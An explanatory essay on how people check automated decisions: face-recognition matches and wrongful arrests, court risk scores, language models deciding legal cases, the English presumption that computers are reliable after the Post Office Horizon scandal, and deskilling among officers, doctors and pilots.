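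The Washington Post concluded that police could probably have cleared most of the people through ordinary checks, such as checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up DNA and fingerprints. New York police arrested a man who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. A rule can cover much of this by requiring detectives to record the candidate's height, tattoos and whereabouts at the time of the crime before asking for a warrant. They would still have to judge whether the findings are good enough to justify asking for one.

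Some officials would leave more to officers' judgement. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested people in four cases without independently corroborating a match, and one of those people pleaded guilty. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said officers must be able to use "common sense and available methods". Two sharp photographs can sometimes make an identification fairly obvious, but people are poor at telling similar strangers apart, and the software has already removed the faces an officer could easily reject.

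Rules about matches also can't prevent a mistaken arrest when the match is correct but the footage shows the wrong person. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. He was the man in the security video, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. The bank had sent the police the wrong clip, and nobody checked the time of the transaction.

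### Two people checking one match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the person operating the system.

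EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A member state could therefore exempt the police searches for which a second check matters most.

The value of the second check depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers check 100 false matches, and each would miss 30 on her own. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 30 that the first missed, so nine get through. If they miss the same ones, all 30 get through, as they would with only one reviewer.

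Face searches probably fall in between. Suppose 20 of the 100 are such close lookalikes that every reviewer accepts them, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the other 80. Each still misses 30 in total, but together they miss about 21. Detroit had already introduced three sign-offs after the Williams case, according to a police statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), but they did not prevent Woodruff's arrest.

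Requiring agreement also loses correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, and their errors are independent, the pair will reject 19%.

A police force could hide the first reviewer's answer and the similarity score from the second reviewer. It could also mix the pair of photographs with pairs that the software did not match, so that the second reviewer does not expect a "yes". It would be better still for the second reviewer to check something other than the face, such as whether the candidate was in the state on the day of the crime. That would help someone like Kimberlee Williams more than another opinion about her photograph, although the AI Act requires only a second verification of the identity.

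### What US courts expect of the police

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police can arrest someone only if they have probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion. If officers violate the amendment, a court may exclude the evidence they found, and the suspect may sue for damages. Courts have applied these rules to cases involving faulty databases for decades.

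In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Phoenix police arrested a driver because their computer showed a warrant for him, and they found marijuana in his car. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but the computer still listed it, apparently because court staff had made a mistake. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence, reasoning that excluding it would not deter clerks, who have no stake in convictions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that police could not reasonably rely on a system that had no means of ensuring its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests.

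*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this to a mistake by the police themselves. Officers in one Alabama county arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant and found drugs and a gun. The warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier, but a neighbouring county's database still listed it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that isolated carelessness does not justify excluding evidence. It said that deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct can justify exclusion, as can repeated or systemic negligence in some circumstances. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the threat of losing evidence gives police a reason to keep their records accurate.

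These rulings do little for someone like Lipps, because an innocent person usually has no incriminating evidence to exclude. *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) is more relevant because it concerned damages. In 2009 an automatic number-plate reader misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and reported a stolen vehicle. The photograph was blurry, and the officers in the camera car radioed the hit without confirming the number by eye. A sergeant followed Green and could have read her plate, but he did not compare it with the number in the alert. The stolen vehicle was a truck, and Green was driving a car. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her.

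A lower court ruled for the city, but the federal appeals court for the western states sent the case back for a jury trial. It held that an unverified hit does not automatically create reasonable suspicion. The sergeant said he had assumed that the officers in the camera car had checked the plate. A jury could find that assumption unreasonable, particularly since the check would have taken seconds. The case also shows that a two-person procedure can fail when nobody has settled who checks.

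Courts have begun to treat face matches similarly. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a Florence detective had arrested for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether Osorio's account is true.

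The detective had a warrant, which would normally help him, but Meredith saw good reason to think a judge would have refused it if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Detroit's rule on attaching the search report to a warrant request addresses the same problem by showing the judge the weaknesses of the match.

Woodruff lost her case in August 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the judge found she had not shown a lack of probable cause, since the victim had picked her from a lineup and the officer was not immediately aware of evidence ruling her out as an accomplice. Her lawyer planned to appeal. The two rulings are compatible because Osorio says there was no evidence but the match, while Woodruff's case also had the lineup. Together they suggest the Constitution may allow an arrest based on a match and a lineup identification, which Detroit's own rules now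 forbid. Neither ruling binds judges elsewhere.

### British law and policy

Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition, so police rely on their general powers, within limits set by human rights, equality and data protection law. An officer still needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to arrest someone after a match. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

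The government plans to legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, calls the existing rules a patchwork. It proposes a legal code of practice, independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Police would be allowed to use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. That condition suits live cameras better than searches of old photographs, where the main danger is how a detective uses the list of possible matches.

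William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he had seen different forces operate live cameras in different ways. He asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards the statute would include. Ministers had not put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. Until it becomes law, forces continue under the existing rules.

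### What police gain from the technology

Police say facial recognition lets them solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. US investigators used it to identify people who attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. They also gathered phone location data and social media posts, so a match was a starting point for further work. The wider investigation produced more than 1,200 convictions. Michigan's state police say that without the software, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which would make investigations slow and expensive.

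In Croydon, south London, fixed live cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. This is good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The police also reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, but this is weaker evidence that the cameras reduce crime, because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras.

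At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions. The other 79 stops may all have followed correct matches, in which case a count of false alerts would not include them. Making the program more accurate would not settle whether police were right to stop those people, because that depends on what police already had reason to suspect.

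## Using risk scores and machine evidence in court

Soon after an arrest, a judge may have to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, the judge first sees a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Psychologists were comparing predictions made by formula with experts' predictions long before courts had computers.

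### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same thing, such as students' grades or whether prisoners would break parole. In all but at most one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview with the person.

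One reason a formula can outperform a judge is that it always gives the same answer for the same facts. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes a study of bail decisions in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program to imitate the judges. The program did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it kept their general approach but not their inconsistency. Judges often released high-risk people whose current charge was minor. In a simulation, another program, trained to predict misconduct, could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

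The tools courts use are mostly much simpler, and their accuracy is modest. If one defendant goes on to offend or miss court and another does not, a typical pretrial tool gives the first a higher risk score about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema that night, but the person knows that the professor broke his leg that morning. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data. Similarly, a judge might learn that a defendant rated low-risk has bought a one-way ticket abroad.

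In 1989 Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. Overriding a yes-or-no recommendation corrects a mistake if the tool was wrong and creates one if it was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding improves decisions overall only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases and a judge overrides it in 180. If she chose those cases at random, she would on average correct 27 mistakes and make 153 new ones. To correct as many mistakes as she makes, she would have to correct 90 of the tool's 150, or 60%.

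### Outcomes nobody sees

Checking whether judges manage this is hard, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again. If she had released all 100, the number could have been anything from 12 to 32.

The judge may have jailed the 20 people because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. If so, a researcher who assumes they would have behaved like released people with the same score will make her look too harsh.

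### Judges who override the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city on the US east coast between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

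Their method works because judges took cases by shift, so within a given shift and period, defendants were assigned to judges almost at random. Angelova and colleagues compared misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges, some of whom released almost everyone, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gave them an estimate of how much misconduct there would have been if nobody had gone to jail. They repeated this for defendants below each score. They could then compare a judge who released 85% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 85% with the lowest scores. Because the release rates were the same, a judge's preference for releasing more people did not count as bad prediction.

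By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error on that figure is wide. Overrides added an average of 2.4 percentage points to the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again. Without the comparison between judges, the data would have shown only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

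Angelova and colleagues also estimate that releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to nearly 15 incidents per 100 defendants, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. These figures imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have misbehaved if released, a lower rate than among those the judges let out. The margin of error is too large to be sure of this, but it suggests that some judges' decisions had little to do with risk.

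The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They did not override it more or less often than their colleagues, and they had similar experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The main difference seems to be in how judges used facts that the tool did not consider:

- The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings such as a threat to the community.
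- They became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.
- In a survey, they put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.
- The better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling instead of setting money bail.

A court can't easily use this result to decide who may override the tool. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, and the comparison above counts a judge as "better" even if there is, say, an 85% chance that she does worse than the tool. The judges also had few chances to discover unusual facts that the tool didn't take into account. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. Judges who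 hear proper arguments might do better.

Experience did not help, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition improves only with good feedback. A judge may hear that a released defendant committed a crime, but never that a jailed one would have caused no trouble. Public pressure does not seem to help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow jail recommendations just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct changed little, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits.

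### Randomised trials of the score

Showing judges the output of a tool that predicts better than most of them may still not improve their decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tests this using interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

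Randomisation should give the two halves about the same number of people who would behave if released without bail, even though nobody knows that number. If judges release 620 such people without bail in one half and 600 in the other, they must have set unnecessary bail for about 20 more people in the second half. Researchers can therefore measure this difference without knowing the total number of mistakes in either half.

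Showing judges the score made no significant difference to the accuracy of their decisions. The tool's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions and would have led to more unnecessary bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same tool with 9,855 cases in Utah, where the judges were much harsher than the tool.

| Share of all cases | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
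|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge set bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Tool recommended against release, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In both places, judges who saw the score agreed with it more often, but only by about six percentage points.

The Wisconsin result is consistent with the finding that most judges predict worse than a tool, because a tool can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the tool ranked defendants. The Wisconsin comparison also reflects the tool's threshold for recommending cash bail. The tool recommended it in about 36% of cases, while judges who had not seen the tool set bail in 25%.

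The Wisconsin result also depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. For violent crime, the judges' decisions were clearly better than the tool's only if failing to set bail for someone who goes on to commit a violent crime is no more than about three times as bad as setting bail for someone harmless. Many people would say it is far worse than that, in which case the data do not show whether the judges' decisions or the tool's were better.

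Judges in Utah made their decisions from documents, without a hearing, and the researchers collected everything the judges saw, including police statements about the arrest. This let the researchers use similar cases to estimate outcomes they could not observe, assuming they had captured all the relevant information in those documents. Whether showing judges the score helped depended largely on how harmful the researchers considered cash bail.

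Imai and colleagues also question how much a judge can learn from a risk score. It predicts what will happen if she releases someone without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Two defendants may both have a 30% risk of arrest, but bail might deter one and cause the other to lose his job and turn to theft. A judge who sets bail only because the score is high is assuming that bail will reduce the risk.

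### When judges have other aims

Judges sometimes depart from a risk score because they have goals other than accurate prediction. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced scores in sentencing partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2024). Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

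Young offenders were an important part of the explanation. They received high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges gave them more lenient sentences. The defendant's age is available to both the tool and the judge, so this is not a broken-leg case. Youth raises the risk score, but the judge may also treat it as a reason to blame the defendant less. In the city in Angelova's study, the law allowed judges deciding bail to consider only future misconduct, so it was fair to test their decisions by how well they predicted it. Sentencing has several legitimate aims, so a judge who gives a 19-year-old a lenient sentence has not necessarily predicted badly.

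Stevenson and Doleac estimated what would have happened if judges had followed the tool by assuming that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That assumption fails if judges know something the score leaves out, so the simulation is less certain than the other results. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation suggested that following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

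Judges' overrides can also create racial disparities, even when the tool makes the same recommendation for everyone with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that departures from the Virginia tool were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low and moderate risks. She found that judges were more likely to override that default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

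Kentucky's judges overrode the default so often that the reform achieved little. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that releases would have risen by 37 percentage points, instead of four, if judges had followed the recommendations.

A recommendation can still influence judges in ways a score alone does not. In a later study, Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, although McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the underlying predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges because they can point to it if a defendant they release commits a crime. This may make judges less afraid of releasing people, but it also gives them a reason to follow a bad recommendation.

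### State v. Loomis

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores was unfair because he could not check them while the company kept its method secret, because they described groups instead of him, and because the tool took his sex into account.

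Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but limited how judges may use the tool. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. The court required any sentencing report with COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

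- the company does not reveal how it calculates the scores;
- the scores rely on data about groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not sentencing.

These warnings are sensible, but a judge can't work out from them how much less weight to give a score of 8 out of 10. They also don't help a defendant show that his own score is wrong.

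Requiring independent reasons is a version of the police rule against arresting someone on a match alone, and it has the same weakness. Loomis's judge said he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have given the same sentence without them. But COMPAS relies heavily on criminal history, which the judge had already read, so treating its scores as corroboration partly counted the same evidence twice. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how strongly lenders relied on a score in practice, whereas the Wisconsin court relied mostly on the judge's account.

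There is little evidence so far that judges follow risk scores blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and that the tool used in Virginia lost influence over time. These findings ease concerns about automation bias, but they don't show that judges make good decisions, since judges can ignore a tool in the wrong cases.

### Language models, precedent and sympathy

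Besides calculating risk, language models can read a case and write a judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Different versions of the case presented the defendant as sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision as consistent or inconsistent with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant was irrelevant to both the law and the question on appeal.

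Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the human judges were influenced by sympathy and hardly at all by precedent. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases and that law students did so in 85%. Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like a judge by changing its instructions, but failed.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a dispute over a car accident that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half the time for the judges. Some versions of the case applied a firm rule, and others applied a flexible standard. The earlier experiment found no evidence that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. If rules don't constrain judges more than standards do, legislators who write a precise rule to control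 judges may achieve less than they expect.

A Washington Post article, reproduced in part by the University of Chicago Law School, suggested that the war crimes result shows either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom. The case for wisdom is weak in this experiment. A judge who favours an appealing war criminal over an unappealing one isn't correcting the law in Aristotle's sense of equity, because how appealing a defendant is has nothing to do with the law's purpose.

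The experiment also doesn't show that a model would identify a case that calls for equity. To test that, researchers could write cases in which following precedent would plainly defeat its purpose, mix them with cases that are merely sympathetic, and compare how often judges and models tell them apart. Thirty-one judges are also a small sample, and running one model many times is not equivalent to asking many independent judges. If a model misapplies a precedent, it may repeat the mistake in every court that uses it, whereas when human judges disagree, an appeal court can choose between their readings.

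### Proposed Rule 707

Software can also supply evidence at trial. Its output might indicate that two voice recordings come from the same person or that a video shows a certain car. If an expert gave the same opinion in a US federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require that the expert's knowledge help the jury and that the opinion rest on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party that offers the program's output without an expert might avoid this test, and the other side would have nobody to cross-examine.

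Proposed Rule 707 would extend the conditions of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert. The wording quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* exempts basic scientific instruments. A court would therefore need to hold a hearing on the output of a voice-matching program but not on a thermometer reading.

The draft rule attracted a lot of criticism. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Critics called the draft premature or too broad, and warned of long side disputes about software. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. This is plausible, because lawyers could see from the rule's conditions for offering evidence without an expert that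 they don't always need one. A judge would then have to assess the program's reliability with no witness to question about it.

Rule 707 is still a proposal. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and the committee above it sent it back in early June for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the advisory committee then planned a conference with technical experts for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

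Even if the rule passes, it will not help people like Loomis. It would bind only federal courts, and its reliability test would cover programs used to help convict someone but not those used in bail or sentencing, where the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply, apart from the rules on privilege.

### The English presumption and the Post Office

Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before that, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer record in evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended doing so. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that civil courts had dropped their own version of the requirement in 1995 without adopting a presumption. The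 presumption therefore applies only in criminal cases.

The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who run the branches as independent businesses, had to make good any shortfall. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing, and the Post Office treated many of these shortfalls as theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, over 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

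The presumption allowed prosecutors to rely on Horizon's figures without first proving that it worked. A subpostmaster who blamed the software needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. In 2010 a court jailed Seema Misra for 15 months after her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of those records. Many subpostmasters also said the Post Office's helpline had told them that nobody else was having problems. Hundreds of unexplained shortfalls in different branches would have suggested a fault in the software, even if one alone might suggest theft.

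The presumption also rests on a mistake about base rates. Suppose branches submit a million monthly accounts, the software falsely reports a shortfall in one of every 10,000, and subpostmasters steal money in another one of every 10,000. That makes 100 false shortfalls and 100 real ones, so only half of the shortfalls are due to theft, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time and it seems reasonable to presume that it works.

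In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in one judgment, and in May 2024 Parliament cancelled most of the rest by law. None of this changed the presumption, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summed up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The paper asked for views on changing the presumption, in a call for evidence that opened in January 2025 and ran for 12 weeks. In September 2026 the government's website still listed the call as closed, with no outcome, and the presumption remained in force.

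The ministry's main worry is that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow down many cases, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, accepts that the presumption speeds up trials but thinks it reflects a naive view of how computers fail.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Thimbleby has proposed a compromise. Prosecutors would first disclose a system's known faults, error logs and security audits, and would have to prove the system reliable only if these records gave reason to doubt it. Disclosure might take a few hours for a well-maintained system. In the Horizon cases, it would have given defendants the records they needed to challenge the presumption. The proposal depends on prosecutors disclosing those records honestly, which is a serious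 weakness when the prosecutor also owns the system.

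## Training people to judge and keeping the skill

Records of a system's faults are useful only to people who can interpret them, and most safeguards in policing and targeting likewise need someone who can recognise a doubtful result. People acquire that ability mainly through practice, and they can lose it when a tool does the work for them. This loss, called deskilling, could leave an organisation with reviewers who have the authority to overrule the software but no longer know when to do so.

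### The argument from practice

Aristotle held that people become just and brave by doing just and brave acts. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applies this to automated warfare. A soldier who wants to do right still needs moral skill, such as the ability to see that a crowd is frightened and not hostile, and only practice develops it. If machines decide whom to attack and with how much force, soldiers lose that practice, and Vallor calls the resulting loss of skill moral deskilling.

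Putting a person in charge of the machine may not help if that person lacks the skill to overrule it. Vallor imagines an officer who must approve or reject a program's counter-attacks on hostile computer networks. To overrule such decisions well, the officer needs to have made many of them, seen the results and been corrected by people who were already good at it. If the program has always made the decisions, nobody in the unit has that experience. An officer who supervises dozens of drones and has a fraction of a second for each veto won't gain it on the job either.

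Vallor would regret the loss of human skill even if machines decided equally well, much as people value a craftsman's skill even when a factory can make the same chair. But she accepts that whether a particular technology deskills its users is an empirical question, since computers have also freed many office workers from filing to do more demanding work. Rules can deskill people too, because an army that makes its officers follow decision trees and legal templates may take away the same practice.

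Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, extend the argument to commanders who use decision-support systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, they argue that a commander who keeps deferring to a tool forms a habit of deferring, even if each recommendation is better than the decision she would have made. They also say that a commander who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence.

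A tool can therefore improve decisions while weakening the judgement of the person who makes them. Suppose an officer is right in 80% of cases alone and 95% with a tool, but after some years of using it would be right in only 70% alone. She would still make more correct decisions than if she had never used the tool, unless it is unavailable in more than 60% of cases. However, an enemy may jam communications on the first day of a war, when the decisions matter most, and every officer who depends on the tool would then drop to 70% at the same time. The 95% may also fall over time if it depended partly on officers catching the tool's mistakes.

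### Whether soldiers learn right and wrong in war

In 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw US soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai in Vietnam and landed between the soldiers and fleeing villagers. Vallor considers this a model of military virtue. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, agrees but doubts that Thompson learned this virtue in war. Thompson had grown up in a family that denounced racial discrimination in Georgia, and had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd adds that most soldiers face too few such situations to form habits from them, and that if only combat could teach military virtue, civilians would be in no position to oversee an army.

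Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing how military institutions work. For example, an air force might start to judge its officers by how many machine-generated targets they approve. The officers would have consciences as good as before, but less opportunity to act on them.

His objection works well for obvious wrongs, because nobody needs practice to recognise a massacre, but it is weaker for the finer judgements in targeting. A decent upbringing does not teach an officer how much to trust an identification based on old phone records, or how many people are likely to be in a house at night. Many of these judgements have right answers, so researchers can test whether people are getting worse at them.

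### What researchers have measured

Technical deskilling means getting worse at a task such as reading an image or flying by hand. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and then ran it on randomly chosen days.

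The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Doctors did all of these examinations without the software. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The confidence interval for that six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in detection rates, but for more than a third of patients nobody had recorded why they needed the examination. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, the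 tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The examinations done with the software give another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software was introduced. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raised detection by about a fifth. If it did the same here, doctors who had lost no skill would have found adenomas in about 21% of the later patients without it, close to the 22.4% they did find. That would suggest the rate fell because the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that such trials exaggerate the software's benefit because the doctors working without it had already become worse, but their data cannot show which explanation is right.

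Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose an ability. If the decline was real, they may simply have been paying less attention on days without the software.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

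| | Before the software | With the software | Without it, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group of Norwegian doctors did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, because those who did most of the later examinations had found more polyps from the start. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other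 days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm may therefore be temporary.

Software may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who started with the software later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in just one study, the Polish one.

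Aviation has a longer record. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience.

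These studies disagree about hand-flying, and neither followed the same pilots over time. Casner's result is more worrying for intelligence and targeting, where the work is mostly keeping track of a situation and noticing when something doesn't fit.

Nobody appears to have measured whether using a decision-support system weakens moral judgement. Vallor relies on argument, as do Ringquist and Thompson, while the studies of doctors and pilots tested technical skills. Researchers could measure the effect by having officers assess fictional target files without the system, before and after a year of using it. Assessors who did not know which answers came first could count the important facts each officer noticed, such as a school next door.

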